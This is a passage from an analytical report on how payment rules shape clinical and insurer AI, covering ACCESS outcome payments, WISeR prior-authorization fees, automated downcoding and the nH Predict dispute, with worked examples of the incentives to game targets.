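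Ody and colleagues also noted that the penalized conditions started with higher readmission rates, so they had further to fall. In Zuckerman and colleagues' figures, rates fell 3.7 percentage points for penalized conditions and 2.2 for others, but relative to their starting rates, the drops were 17 and 14 percent. After correcting for both problems, Ody and colleagues could not distinguish the penalized group from the comparison groups. They concluded that the penalties either had no effect or lowered readmissions across the whole system by about half as much as earlier researchers had thought.

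None of this shows that hospitals cheated, because the claim format changed for unrelated reasons. But an ambient scribe or coding AI that adds diagnoses could make a hospital's score look better in the same way, at least until Medicare recalibrates its expectations.

#### The dispute over deaths

A hospital can also lower its readmissions by turning away people who need to come back. Wadhera, Joynt Maddox and colleagues (2018), in *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality Among Medicare Beneficiaries*, studied 8.3 million hospital stays. Before Congress announced the penalties, the death rate within 30 days of discharge among heart failure patients rose by 0.27 percentage points from one study period to the next. After the announcement, it rose by 0.49 points. For pneumonia, the rise went from 0.04 to 0.26 points. Most of the increase was among patients who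 died without being readmitted, as one would expect if hospitals were turning sick people away.

However, in the same study, the researchers found no significant increase linked to the start of the penalties when they counted all deaths within 45 days of admission, including those in hospital. If hospitals began sending dying patients home or to hospice sooner, deaths after discharge would rise even if no more people died. Khera, Dharmarajan and colleagues (2018) found that deaths after discharge for heart failure and pneumonia were already rising before the program, and that the trend did not change when it began. On balance, the evidence doesn't establish that the penalties killed people, but data of this kind would make it hard to rule out an effect of a few deaths per thousand patients.

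#### Predicting who will return

Many hospitals responded by scoring patients at discharge. A common tool is the LACE index, which van Walraven, Dhalla and colleagues published in 2010. It gives up to 19 points for length of stay, acute admission, other illnesses (comorbidity) and emergency visits in the previous six months. Mrs. Dunn gets 4 points for four days in hospital, 3 for an unplanned admission and 1 for uncomplicated diabetes. She had no emergency visits in that period, so her total is 8. Hospitals often treat a score of 10 or more as high risk, so a nurse might not call her.

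Such scores are only moderately accurate. Kansagara, Englander and colleagues (2011) reviewed 26 models in *Risk Prediction Models for Hospital Readmission*. Nine models tested on large American populations gave a higher score to a patient who returned than to one who didn't between 55 and 65 percent of the time. A coin toss would do so half the time. A high score also doesn't show whether a phone call would help the patient.

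LACE predicts death or readmission, while the penalty counts only readmission. If a model were trained on readmission alone, a patient who died at home on day 12 would have the same label in the data as one who recovered. The model would then direct nurses away from some of the patients in most danger.

### British targets

The English government first tried targets backed mainly by managers' fear of losing their jobs. From 2001 it published ratings of zero to three stars for hospital organizations, and later for ambulance services. *What's measured is what matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) reports that the share of patients who spent more than four hours in emergency departments fell from 23 percent in 2002 to 5.3 percent in the spring of 2004.

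Bevan and Hood also collected evidence of gaming. Some patients waited outside in ambulances because the four hours didn't start until they came through the door. Ambulance services had to reach 75 percent of life-threatening calls within eight minutes, and inspectors found that about a third of the services had "corrected" some response times. The share of calls that a service classed as life-threatening ranged from under 10 percent to over 50 percent. At an eye hospital in Bristol, staff met the target for new appointments by delaying follow-up visits, which had no target, and at least 25 patients lost vision over two years. Bevan and Hood could not say how much of the overall improvement was real, because nobody had audited the data systematically.

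In 2004 the United Kingdom introduced the Quality and Outcomes Framework, which made roughly a quarter of family doctors' income depend on 146 quality indicators. In *Pay-for-Performance Programs in Family Practices in the United Kingdom*, Doran, Fullwood and colleagues (2006) found that the median English practice met the clinical targets for 83.4 percent of eligible patients in the first year. Practices could exclude patients for whom a target was unsuitable. Most excluded few patients (the median was 6 percent), but 91 practices excluded more than 15 percent.

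The scheme's longer-term results were disappointing. *Effects of Pay for Performance on the Quality of Primary Care in England* (Campbell, Reeves and colleagues, 2009) found that care for asthma and diabetes improved faster just after the scheme began and then leveled off. For asthma and heart disease, the parts of care that the scheme did not reward got worse. Serumaga, Ross-Degnan and colleagues (2011) followed 470,725 patients with high blood pressure and found no effect on blood pressure control, strokes, heart attacks or deaths, perhaps because doctors were already improving before the scheme began. Carey, Nightingale and colleagues (2009) found that doctors increasingly recorded blood pressures just below 150, the threshold for payment. Some of those patients may have improved, but the same pattern would appear if doctors who saw a reading of 152 measured again until they got 149.

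### How ACCESS works

ACCESS stands for Advancing Chronic Care with Effective, Scalable Solutions. It is voluntary and open only to people in traditional Medicare. If Mrs. Dunn belongs to a private Medicare Advantage plan she can't join, so assume here that she doesn't. CMS's *Model Payment Amounts and Performance Targets* sets the yearly rates through December 2027:

| Track | Who qualifies | First year | Later years |
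|---|---|---|---|
| Early heart, kidney and metabolic | People with high blood pressure, or two of: abnormal blood fats, excess weight, prediabetes | $360 | $180 |
| Heart, kidney and metabolic | People with diabetes, moderate kidney disease or artery disease | $420 | $210 |
| Muscles and joints | People with pain for more than three months | $180 | None |
| Behavioral health | People with depression or anxiety | $180 | $90 |

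The rates include the 20 percent that patients normally owe. A company may waive that share for everyone, in which case it receives at most $288 for a patient's first year in the early track. *CMS to add more chronic conditions to ACCESS model in 2027* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that in September CMS announced a longer payment period for muscle and joint conditions and, from spring 2027, four more tracks for heart failure, chronic lung disease, substance use and tobacco.

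Patients sign up directly with a company or through a doctor's referral. In November Medicare was mailing them letters about the program, according to NCPA's *CMS is spreading the word on ACCESS* (2026), from a pharmacists' association. CMS's *Advancing Chronic Care with Effective, Scalable Solutions (ACCESS) Model Request for Applications* sets out what happens next:

1. The company explains that the program is a test, then checks with CMS whether the patient is eligible. CMS randomly assigns about one person in ten to a control group, which can't use that track for a year.
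2. The company confirms the diagnosis and records the patient's consent. After 90 days the patient may leave or switch companies at any time.
3. The company sends CMS the patient's starting measurements, then new ones about every three months and a final set at the end of the year.

CMS pays the company half of the Medicare share in monthly installments over six months. It holds back the other half until the year is over.

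#### The targets

For most measures, a patient can succeed by reaching a fixed level or by improving enough from the starting point.

| Measure | Fixed level | Or improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Systolic blood pressure (the upper number) | Below 130 | Down by 15 |
| Weight | Body mass index below 30, with no more than 5% gained | Down by 5% |
| HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar, in diabetes | Below 7.5% | Down by 1 percentage point |
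| LDL cholesterol, if abnormal | Below 100, or below 70 with artery disease | Down by 30 |
| Depression questionnaire (PHQ-9) | Below 10, if the patient started there | Down by 5 points |
| Lower back disability score, out of 100 | | Down by 8 points |

The patient must meet every target that applies. Suppose Mrs. Dunn starts with a systolic pressure of 146, an HbA1c of 8.2 percent and a body mass index of 31. A year later her systolic pressure is 128 and her HbA1c is 7.1 percent, both large improvements, but CMS counts her as a failure because her body mass index has fallen only to 30.1. If a patient has an independent 80 percent chance of meeting each of three targets, the chance of meeting all three is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 percent.

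A company earns its full payment if at least half of its patients succeed. Below half, CMS pays in proportion, so a company with a 40 percent success rate gets 40 ÷ 50, or 80 percent, of the full payment. CMS never withholds more than half of the payment, so the amount stops falling once the success rate drops below 25 percent, although CMS may expel companies that do too badly.

The companies measure the results themselves. For blood pressure, they must use a validated upper-arm cuff that sends timestamped readings automatically, with no manual entry, and each report must average at least three readings. Blood tests must come from accredited laboratories or approved devices. Patients may weigh themselves at home and report the result.

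### Low rates and automation

The early track pays $288 for the first year, or $24 a month, which must also cover the blood pressure cuff. If a nurse costs $60 an hour with overhead (an invented figure), that pays for 24 minutes of the nurse's time each month. For depression or back pain, the payment covers 12 minutes. A company can hardly run a traditional clinic on these rates, so they favor software that does most of the work by itself.

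Executives on both sides of the argument over ACCESS agree that its payment rates are low. In Fierce Healthcare's *A deeper dive into the ACCESS Model*, Brandon Ballinger of Empirical Health, an AI company that treats heart disease risk, says that with these rates "you have to use software, not just headcount, to deliver care." Omada Health, a large digital health company, stayed out of the first group of participants because it judged that the payments would not cover the cost of good care. Two other large companies, Hinge Health and Sword Health, also stayed out. Companies can instead be paid for each remote monitoring service they provide. CMS had planned to stop making these payments to third parties, but *CMS postpones RPM payment halt for 2 years* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that they will now continue until 2029.

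By April, CMS had accepted more than 150 organizations, including Doctronic, which makes an AI doctor; the device makers Withings and Whoop; and Aledade, which helps practices run ACOs. PALTmed (2026), an association of long-term care clinicians, reports that most of the accepted organizations had never served Medicare patients. Ashul Govil, medical director of a participating company, told Fierce Healthcare that most participants had never really delivered care or shown results for patients.

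PHTI summarizes the evidence that software can do this work. In randomized trials, assistive AI helped reduce blood pressure. The evidence for an autonomous coaching program is a pilot study without a comparison group, in which blood pressure fell meaningfully over 24 weeks. People often enroll in such programs when their readings are unusually high, so some of that fall would probably have happened anyway. The FDA is running a pilot in which companies can use some devices in ACCESS before the agency authorizes them. CMS's *ACCESS Technical Frequently Asked Questions* explains that patients must give extra consent and that the makers must collect data on how the devices perform.

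The low rates reward cheap software whether or not it works well. If a program costs $5 per patient per month, the company spends $60 per patient a year and collects at least $144, even if nobody improves. A company that spends $250 per patient a year on nurses makes money only if at least about 44 percent of its patients succeed. CMS can remove the first company only after seeing a year of results. ACCESS will therefore probably attract more automation than proof that the automation helps, though this is only a prediction.

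### Which patients a revenue-maximizing system would pursue

Suppose a company enrolls 100 people with high blood pressure who don't need to meet any other difficult target. It waives the patients' share, so full payment is $28,800. If n is the number of patients and s the number who succeed, the rules give

- $144 × n if fewer than a quarter succeed
- $576 × s if between a quarter and a half succeed
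- $288 × n if half or more succeed

The company's software predicts who will succeed with routine care and what it would cost to add one more success in each group. The figures below are invented.

| Patients' starting blood pressure | Number | Successes from routine care | Cost of one more success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already below 130 | 20 | 18 | $100 |
| A few points above 130 | 30 | 18 | $100 |
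| Far above 130 | 30 | 9 | $300 |
| Far above 130, and they rarely answer messages | 20 | 1 | $900 |

Routine care produces 46 successes and earns $26,496. Four more successes would earn another $2,304, and the cheapest four, all in patients at or near the target, would cost $400 in total. The next success would earn nothing. Software tuned to maximize profit would therefore stop there, leaving 50 patients short of their targets, including most of those with dangerously high blood pressure. It would never pursue that last group, because a success there costs $900 and can earn at most $576.

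#### Dropping patients

In the middle range, payment depends only on the number of successes. If the company could remove eight failing patients, its 46 successes would still earn $26,496, and it would save the cost of their care. The rules make this hard after enrollment. A company may remove patients only for reasons such as a move or lost contact, and patients who quit or stop responding still count as failures.

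It is easier to avoid such patients at the start. A company can advertise mainly to people who are comfortable with apps. It also has 60 days to report the starting measurements, and CMS unenrolls anyone whose measurements don't arrive, so a company could drop a patient by not sending a discouraging first reading. But a company well above 50 percent has the opposite incentive. If 60 of its 100 patients succeed, it can take on 20 very difficult ones and still collect $288 for each.

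#### Measuring again

A company may submit the final blood pressure at any time from 90 days before the end of the year to 60 days after it, a window of 150 days. Suppose a patient's true average is 134, and the mean of three readings typically strays from it by about 6 points. The chance that any one report comes in below 130 is about 25 percent. If the company checks ten times during the window and sends the first good result, the chance of success is

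1 − 0.75^10 ≈ 94%

assuming the ten checks are independent. The patient is no healthier than before. The same trick works in reverse at enrollment, where an unusually high first reading makes a drop of 15 easier to achieve. CMS first planned to require final results even from patients who reached their targets early, so as to confirm that the improvement had lasted. Under the current rules, companies still report later readings, but CMS doesn't cancel a success if the patient gets worse.

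#### What the safeguards cover

| Shortcut | Rule against it | What the rule leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Enroll people who are already healthy | CMS pays half the rate if every measure starts on target | In the two heart and kidney tracks, CMS pays the full rate if another clinician referred the patient |
| Drop people who are failing | Lost patients count as failures | Selective advertising and unreported first readings |
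| Measure until the number is good | Automatic cuffs, averages of three readings, audits of device logs | A long window, and weights that patients report themselves |
| Treat too aggressively | CMS looks for excessive treatment and can expel the company | The blood pressure target has no lower limit |

Overtreatment is a concern because many of these patients are old. A systolic pressure of 105 counts as a success even if it makes a patient dizzy and she falls. Others bill Medicare separately for drugs, so an extra prescription costs the company treating her nothing.

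CMS reduces payment if more than a tenth of a company's patients start certain services elsewhere for the same condition, such as physical therapy for back pain. This rule discourages duplicate care, but it could also harm patients by giving the company a reason to talk them out of physical therapy they need.

The rule for mistaken diagnoses is better designed. Some people have high blood pressure readings only in a clinic, because they are nervous there. If a company learns this from home readings and reports it, CMS removes the patient but lets the company keep up to two months of payment. If the company hides the readings, it must repay everything.

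### Where outcome payment fits

Patients want to avoid strokes and have less pain, and they care about the number of visits or diagnoses only as far as these help. Paying for outcomes matches those goals more closely than any other payment method in this report. It also lets companies choose how to achieve the outcomes, so a company that finds a weekly text message works as well as a visit keeps the savings. ACCESS measures improvement from each patient's own starting point, which makes sicker patients more attractive to companies than a single fixed target would.

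Payment for results needs an outcome that somebody can measure within a reasonable time and trace to the care. Even the ACCESS tracks, which CMS chose partly for this reason, don't always have one. For diabetes and kidney disease, CMS requires two kidney tests but sets no target, because kidney disease progresses too variably and experts don't agree on what to aim for. Companies succeed on these measures by submitting the test results, so they are process measures. CMS doesn't count the condition of Mrs. Dunn's retinas toward payment.

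Most primary care is even harder to pay for by results. When a patient comes in with a cough, the doctor has to decide whether it is pneumonia. If it is a cold, the right outcome is that nothing happens, and the patient would probably recover whatever the doctor did. PHTI also notes that when several programs and clinicians treat one patient over months, it is hard to tell which of them produced the improvement. Barr (2026), in *VBC Risk Is Outpacing Provider Readiness, CMS Must Act*, adds that many practices lack the systems to measure outcomes, which is one reason earlier programs had mixed results.

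Chance also affects small practices more. If a practice's true success rate is 55 percent and 20 of its patients finish the program in a half-year, chance alone will put it below the 50 percent threshold about a quarter of the time. A company with 2,000 patients and the same success rate would almost never fall below it.

Doctors outside the program can be paid through it without taking this risk. CMS pays them about $30 for reviewing an update on a patient, up to about $100 a year. The pharmacists' association promotes this to its members as $100 per patient for three contacts a year. The payment is an ordinary fee for each service and doesn't depend on whether the patient improves.

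ACCESS has no outcome results yet. Under the rules, companies can't submit final scores for pain and depression before January 2027, or final blood pressures before April. These results alone won't show how much of the improvement the companies caused, because some patients would have got better anyway. The control group, which the readmission penalties and the British scheme never had, should help with that. But patients in the control group don't get the companies' blood pressure cuffs, so the comparison will probably show more about spending and hospital stays than about blood pressure.

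## Software that works for the payer: prior authorization, downcoding and denials

Payers write the rules that providers' software responds to, and they also run their own software, usually to reduce spending. An insurer can use it to refuse to cover a treatment in advance, stop covering care already under way, or pay less than the doctor billed.

### The case for review

A doctor paid by the procedure earns as much from a useless procedure as from a useful one, and the patient bears the risks of both. Insurers therefore require doctors to get their approval, called prior authorization, before providing many expensive treatments. PHTI's *Administrative AI* (2026), which summarizes another of the institute's workshops, cites estimates that prior authorization reduces medical and drug spending by as much as 5 percent.

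CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025) argues for prior authorization in traditional Medicare. It cites MedPAC's estimate that traditional Medicare spent between $1.9 billion and $5.8 billion in 2022 on services with little or no clinical benefit. Patients in private Medicare Advantage plans, which require prior authorization far more often, received 9.2 percent fewer such services. After Medicare began requiring it for five outpatient treatments, including eyelid surgery and botulinum injections, its spending on them fell from $51 million in the last six months of 2019 to $35 million in the same months of 2023.

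Lower spending doesn't show that the patients who went without care didn't need it. The best evidence on this question comes from an earlier Medicare program that required approval for repeated, non-emergency ambulance rides. Evaluators found no increase in emergency visits, hospital stays or deaths, even though Medicare had refused some patients' rides. But patients may find it easier to replace a refused ambulance ride than a refused operation.

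### WISeR: paying companies to refuse care

Traditional Medicare has seldom required prior authorization. In January 2026 CMS began WISeR, a six-year test of prior authorization in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. In each state, a private company uses AI and human clinicians to review requests for more than a dozen kinds of service, including steroid injections in the spine, neck fusions and implanted nerve stimulators. A provider can treat the patient without asking first, but the company then reviews the claim before Medicare pays it.

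Medicare's ordinary contractors receive what their reviews cost them, as GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) explains. The WISeR companies instead receive a share of the money that Medicare doesn't spend. CMS's *WISeR Model Participant Guide* gives the calculation for each refused request:

fee = 25% × average regional cost × (1 − discount) × quality multiplier

The average regional cost is what Medicare normally pays for the service and most other items billed with it. The discount is the share of such claims that Medicare's contractors already denied on medical grounds in 2025, because the company can't take credit for those savings.

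Suppose Mrs. Dunn has traditional Medicare and her doctor wants to give her a spinal injection for back pain. If the average cost is $1,000 (an invented figure), the discount is 3 percent and the company has a good quality score, the fee is $242.50.

| What happens to the request | What the company earns |
|---|---|
| The company approves it | $0 |
| The company refuses it, and her doctor gives up | $242.50 |
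| The company refuses it, then approves a new request within 120 days | $0 |
| The company refuses it four times within 120 days | $242.50, once |
| The company refuses it, she has the injection anyway, and her doctor wins an appeal | $0, and the company returns any fee it has received |

The company may also refuse a request because of a technical error or missing documents. If nobody resubmits the request, the company can earn the same fee as it would for a refusal on medical grounds. The formula counts every refusal that isn't reversed as money saved, and it subtracts nothing if Mrs. Dunn has surgery or takes opioids instead. CMS plans to monitor such substitutions separately.

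#### What offsets the reward

CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* lists several safeguards, including a requirement that a licensed clinician confirm every refusal. The software can approve a request without a clinician, so refusals are more expensive to produce. The requirement protects patients only if the clinician really reconsiders the case, and EFF, a digital rights group that sued CMS for its WISeR records, points to research showing that AI recommendations often influence human decisions.

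CMS also scores each company on accuracy and speed, partly by auditing its decisions, but the scores have little effect on payment. A company that earns fewer than 60 percent of the available quality points still gets 90 percent of the fee, or $218.25 in Mrs. Dunn's case. It could recover the difference by issuing 11 percent more paid refusals. CMS can also withhold payment from a company that performs badly or remove it, and the threat of losing the contract probably matters more than the reduced fee.

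The other main safeguard is the provider's right to try again. Providers can resubmit a refused request as often as they like and ask to speak to a clinician with relevant expertise, and the company bears the cost of each new review. To see how much this discourages wrongful refusals, let w be the chance that a doctor whose valid request was refused comes back and wins. PHTI puts an insurer's cost for each round of prior authorization at $40 to $50. At $45, and with one extra round for each doctor who returns, the company's expected gain from refusing a valid request is

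$242.50 × (1 − w) − $45 × w

This is positive unless w is above about 84 percent, and doctors may not return that often. In Medicare Advantage, according to PHTI, providers and patients appeal only 12 percent of refusals, although 82 percent of those appeals succeed. Resubmitting a WISeR request is easier than filing a formal appeal, so more doctors will probably do it. The calculation also leaves out audits and the cost of the clinician who signs the first refusal. Still, losing a fee deters the company only when somebody contests the decision.

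Since July, providers have been able to earn an exemption by submitting at least 10 requests and having at least 90 percent of them approved. This spares careful doctors the paperwork. But the company decides which requests count as approved, and it earns no fee for refusing requests from exempt providers.

#### The first year

Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett published the first study of WISeR's effects in *JAMA* in October 2026. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) summarizes their figures for the first six months. Spinal steroid injections fell by about 15 percent relative to other states, and the other targeted services fell by about 20 percent. Services that WISeR didn't cover showed no significant change, which makes a general decline in care an unlikely explanation. The records included patients with every kind of insurance, so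 the fall among Medicare patients may have been larger.

The study could not determine whether patients had needed the treatments, as the University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use* acknowledges, so it can't support the title of Levin-Scherz's piece, which calls the lost care "low value." A fall in use also would not show whether requests were refused, approved late, or never made because doctors had stopped asking, in which case the companies earn nothing.

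CMS expects a decision within three days, but records EFF obtained show that one request went unanswered for 83 days. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* reports that Medicare denied payment to doctors in Arizona whose requests the company Zyter had approved, because their claims lacked a tracking number that often arrived days later. An April survey of 16 hospitals by the Washington State Hospital Association found that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that patients used to have within about two weeks.

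In *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, Hanson describes warning letters that CMS sent to four of the six companies between January and March. Genzeon, in New Jersey, had 459 decision letters outstanding, and Zyter had sent none. Genzeon took responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes, while Zyter blamed technical problems and a short start-up period. Innovaccer, in Ohio, had warned CMS before the launch that its software wasn't ready and that the company would automatically approve every request until the software was ready.

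Much of this looks like a rushed launch rather than a scheme to profit from refusals. Lateness alone earns a company no fee, and neither does automatic approval. Virtix, the company in Washington, fits the critics' account better. It refused more requests than it approved in the first three months, according to EFF, and CMS told it that its "denial patterns" raised questions. Virtix and one other company together refused more than 20,000 requests in that time. These counts don't show how many of the requests met Medicare's criteria. In a June letter, members of Congress asked CMS for numbers that would help, including how often providers appeal and how often they win (Office of Rep. DelBene, 2026).

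GAO decided in May that CMS should have submitted WISeR to Congress before starting it. In June, a House committee voted to cut off the program's funding, but that bill stalled. In July, the Senate rejected an attempt to repeal the program in a party-line vote (Olsen, 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*). The temporary spending law that keeps WISeR running expires on December 11. In an internal plan from 2025, CMS considered adding more urgent services in later years, including cancer treatment and air ambulances.

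### Automatic downcoding

Private insurers have also begun to adjust bills after the visit. Under a policy in effect since October 1, 2025, the insurer Cigna can lower certain high-level visit codes by one level when the information on the claim doesn't appear to support them. For established patients, the policy covers codes 99214 and 99215. Cigna said it was aiming at the small minority of doctors who bill higher levels than their peers, and that doctors could contest a reduction by sending in the medical record. Practices whose records consistently support their codes can ask to leave the program.

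A claim shows little of the decisions or time that justify a visit level. When Mrs. Dunn came in with a cough and a fever, her doctor considered pneumonia and a hospital stay. If tests had ruled out pneumonia, the claim might have listed only a cough, giving software little evidence that the visit was complex. Doctors can protect themselves from downcoding by listing more of the patient's illnesses on each claim, and scribes and coding AI make that easy.

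The sums involved explain why insurers automate this step. At Medicare's rates, moving a visit from 99214 to 99213 saves $40.42. If reading the chart costs an insurer about as much as a round of prior authorization, $40 to $50, checking each visit by hand would lose money even if every code were wrong. The doctor faces a similar problem. PHTI puts a provider's cost for a round of prior authorization at $20 to $30. If contesting a reduced code costs $25, the doctor should bother only when the chance of winning is above

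$25 ÷ $40.42 ≈ 62%

An insurer could therefore keep money from many wrong payment reductions because each is too small to be worth appealing, so a low number of appeals would be weak evidence that its software was accurate.

Some other insurers compare a doctor's visit levels with those of peers who treat similar patients, and others pay less for particular additions to a bill. PHTI reports that these programs are poorly documented and that their effect on total spending is unknown. Several insurers have paused, delayed or withdrawn them after objections from doctors and state regulators. Legislators in Missouri and Indiana introduced bills in 2026 to restrict downcoding by AI.

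The insurers have a reasonable complaint, since doctors who use scribes bill somewhat more and nobody knows how much of the increase is accurate. But automatic downcoding replaces the higher code with a lower one without verifying either.

### A forecast that became a target

Under capitation, Medicare Advantage insurers keep what they save when a member leaves a nursing home sooner. UnitedHealth, the largest of them, owns a company formerly called naviHealth, which manages members' care after they leave the hospital. Its nH Predict software forecasts how long a patient will need care by comparing her with earlier patients.

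In November 2023, the estates of two members sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota. They allege that the company used forecasts from the nH Predict software in place of doctors' judgment to end coverage too early, and that the software was wrong 90 percent of the time. UnitedHealth says that nH Predict helps staff and families plan care and doesn't make coverage decisions.

The 90 percent figure is the share of appealed refusals that were reversed. The complaint also says that only about 0.2 percent of members appeal. At those rates, 10,000 refusals would lead to about 20 appeals and 18 reversals. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the error rate among the other 9,980 refusals can't be estimated from these appeals. Those refusals can't be assumed correct either, since many patients are too ill to appeal or don't know that they can.

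The news site STAT reported in 2023 that naviHealth had told employees to keep nursing home stays within 1 percent of the length its software forecast. If that account is right, managers turned an ordinary forecast into a target. In 2024, a Senate subcommittee reported that the share of requests for care after a hospital stay that UnitedHealthcare refused had risen from 10.9 percent in 2020 to 22.7 percent in 2022. Those figures don't show how many refusals were wrong or how many the software caused.

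Suppose three patients like Mrs. Dunn recovered from pneumonia in a nursing home in 8, 14 and 20 days. The average is 14, so a model that forecasts 14 days for the next such patient is working correctly. But if staff end coverage on day 14, a patient who needs 20 days loses coverage for the last six. If the developer later retrained the model on stays that staff had cut short, its forecasts would be even shorter, and such patients would lose more days.

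CMS told Medicare Advantage insurers in February 2024 that they may use software to predict the length of a stay but may not end coverage based on that prediction alone. A year later, the Minnesota judge dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let two contract claims go forward because the members' plan documents had said clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, and a court could, without rewriting Medicare's rules, determine whether UnitedHealth had kept that promise. He did not decide whether software had replaced the doctors.

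### When both sides automate

Providers respond to stricter review by writing more. If an insurer refuses Mrs. Dunn's injection because the note doesn't mention earlier physical therapy, her clinic can have its scribe ask every patient with back pain about physical therapy. Nearly all the notes the insurer receives then meet the requirement, including some that record a patient's vague answer as a completed course of treatment. The requirement no longer separates patients who need the injection from those who don't, so the insurer asks for something else, perhaps the therapist's records. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky, whose policy brief collected vendors' claims about scribes and revenue, call the billing version of this a coding arms race.

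Participants in PHTI's workshop said they had already seen "bot wars," in which automated exchanges multiply the messages about a single request. One provider complained that "bots don't get tired of asking questions." Software makes each exchange cheaper, but the lower cost encourages more exchanges. By PHTI's figures, one round of prior authorization costs the two sides about $70 combined. If automation cut that to $35 but raised the average number of rounds per request from one and a half to four, the total cost of a request would rise from $105 to $140.

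It isn't known whether this has happened overall. Insurers and vendors report that AI speeds up particular steps, but PHTI finds no evidence yet of a lower average cost per claim once the price of the software is included. For this it cites *The AI Arms Race in Health Insurance Utilization Review* by Michelle Mello and colleagues (*Health Affairs*, January 2026).

Technology could reduce some of the waste. More than 5,000 procedure codes require approval from at least one of four large American insurers, but only 3 percent require it from all four. Much of the back-and-forth concerns missing documents or mismatched records, and software that checks the insurer's requirements during the visit could prevent it. According to the pharmacy company Optum Rx's own figures, a pilot with Cleveland Clinic cut appeals by 88 percent and refusals for missing information by 68 percent. A federal rule will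 also require many insurers to exchange requests and decisions electronically from January 2027.

Faster exchange of information helps less when the doctor and the insurer disagree about treatment. If a doctor asks for 18 sessions of physical therapy and the insurer's guideline supports 12, software can approve the 12 immediately, but somebody still has to decide about the other six. If provider software becomes better at justifying those extra sessions, approvals and spending will go up.

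#### Errors that many systems share

With many hospitals and insurers involved, one might expect their software's mistakes to average out. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, explain when they don't. They divide each AI system's action into a part that corrects a real error and a leftover part that doesn't. If there are N systems, the leftover part of each has variance σ², and the average correlation between any two is ρ, then

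variance of the average = (1 − ρ)σ² ÷ N + ρσ²

Only the first term shrinks as more systems join. Suppose 100 clinics use coding AI whose errors typically come to $10 a visit. If the errors are independent, the average across the clinics will typically be off by $1. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average will be off by about $7, and adding another thousand clinics will hardly reduce that.

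Ross and colleagues tested the idea in finance by giving seven language models 64 trading scenarios. They found that leftover behavior was more alike in pairs of more capable models, whether or not the same company had made both. In a simulated market, the models generally brought prices closer to their true value. When all the models read the same false commentary, pricing errors rose to five to seven times the level with purely random traders.

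An appendix applies the model to medical billing, where providers' software pushes bills up and insurers' software pushes them down. It is a sketch with no billing data or simulation, but the danger it describes is plausible. If several insurers' models learned to associate a phrase from one popular AI scribe with invalid claims, they could reject valid claims from thousands of doctors at once. Each side's software would then learn from data shaped by the other's, so an improvement on one side could cause new errors on the other.

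Even if the upward and downward errors canceled in total, they wouldn't cancel for each clinic. Suppose two clinics each bill 450 of their 1,000 visits at 99214 and the rest at 99213. The first installs a scribe and moves 100 visits up to 99214, which brings in an extra $4,042. The insurer responds by cutting its rate for 99214 by 5 percent, or $6.78 a visit. The first clinic loses $3,729 on its 550 visits at that level but is still $313 ahead, before paying for the scribe. The second loses $3,051, though its billing didn't change.

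PHTI warns of this outcome and cites federal data suggesting that providers without such tools are more often small, rural or independent. Downcoding that targets doctors who bill more than their peers would spare many of these providers. But a small practice with unusually sick patients could still look like an outlier, and it may lack the detailed notes and the staff to win an appeal.

Software on either side can hurt patients. If a scribe moves Mrs. Dunn's visit up a level, she pays $8.08 more for her usual 20 percent share under traditional Medicare. If she had private insurance, downcoding would lower her share of the bill, but a refused injection could leave her in pain while her doctor's office and the insurer exchange messages. Premiums and taxes ultimately pay for both sides' software.

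## Are payers the ones who set the goals?

Doctors' software and insurers' software push bills in opposite directions, but both respond to payment rules. That suggests an argument about who is really in charge:

1. The rewards a buyer can earn shape the clinical AI that it puts to use.
2. Payment rules largely determine those rewards.
3. Payers write the payment rules.
4. So payers in effect set the objectives of clinical AI.

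Each premise is partly true, but together they support only a weaker conclusion. Payment rules strongly affect which products spread and often affect how buyers configure them, but they seldom determine what a model learned in training. Payers also aren't the only ones who write these rules.

### Which objective payers could set

The argument is strongest for selection pressure, because hospitals that get no separate payment for AI favor products that save or earn them money. Jain, Cheatham and colleagues (2024), in *Why AI Is Good for Our Health but May Hurt Our Wallets*, trace this partly to small technology budgets. They put American spending on health information technology at about $46 billion a year, most of which already goes to records systems, equipment, security and staff. AI companies therefore have to get their revenue elsewhere, often from the payments for care.

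Mammography is an older example. The FDA approved software that marks suspicious spots on mammograms in 1998, and its use spread after Medicare began paying for it in 2001. *When Better Artificial Intelligence Widens the Adoption Gap in Health Care* (Fooken, Kalay and Uyanik, 2026) recounts that large studies found no gain in diagnostic accuracy. Medicare had no part in training the software, but its payments probably helped keep a weak product in use.

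The argument is weaker for operating goals, since managers choose the settings themselves, and it usually fails for trained objectives.

One company has proposed an exception. Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Disagreement*, describe how their firm, Altitude, would train software on the occasions when doctors override its advice. Each override counts as a preference for the doctor's choice, a, over the software's recommendation, r. In simplified form, the model's estimate of how likely that preference is would be

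P(a preferred to r) = σ(β × [R(s, a, c) − R(s, r, c)])

Here s is the patient's condition, c is the payment contract, and R is the value of an action. β reflects how capable the doctor is in that area of medicine, and σ turns any number into a probability. The contract is part of the value the model learns.

Suppose the software recommends that a family doctor start a heart failure drug, and the doctor refers the patient to a cardiologist instead. Under fee-for-service, the referral produces more billable visits. Under a contract that pays for results, delaying treatment loses money. If β is 1 and the referral is worth 1 more than the drug under fee-for-service and 1 less under the results-based contract, the model predicts override rates of 73 percent and 27 percent, respectively. Singh and colleagues would also check the model against patients' results, and they consider the ACCESS targets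 the cleanest source of outcome labels.

They have not yet reported tests of the method, but they describe one way it could go wrong. If an organization has a financial incentive to limit cardiology referrals and has taught its doctors to make few, their overrides will build that incentive into the model by training it to stop suggesting referrals. Doctors can't override a suggestion that never appears, so the software would get no feedback showing that some patients needed a referral.

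### What buyers want besides money

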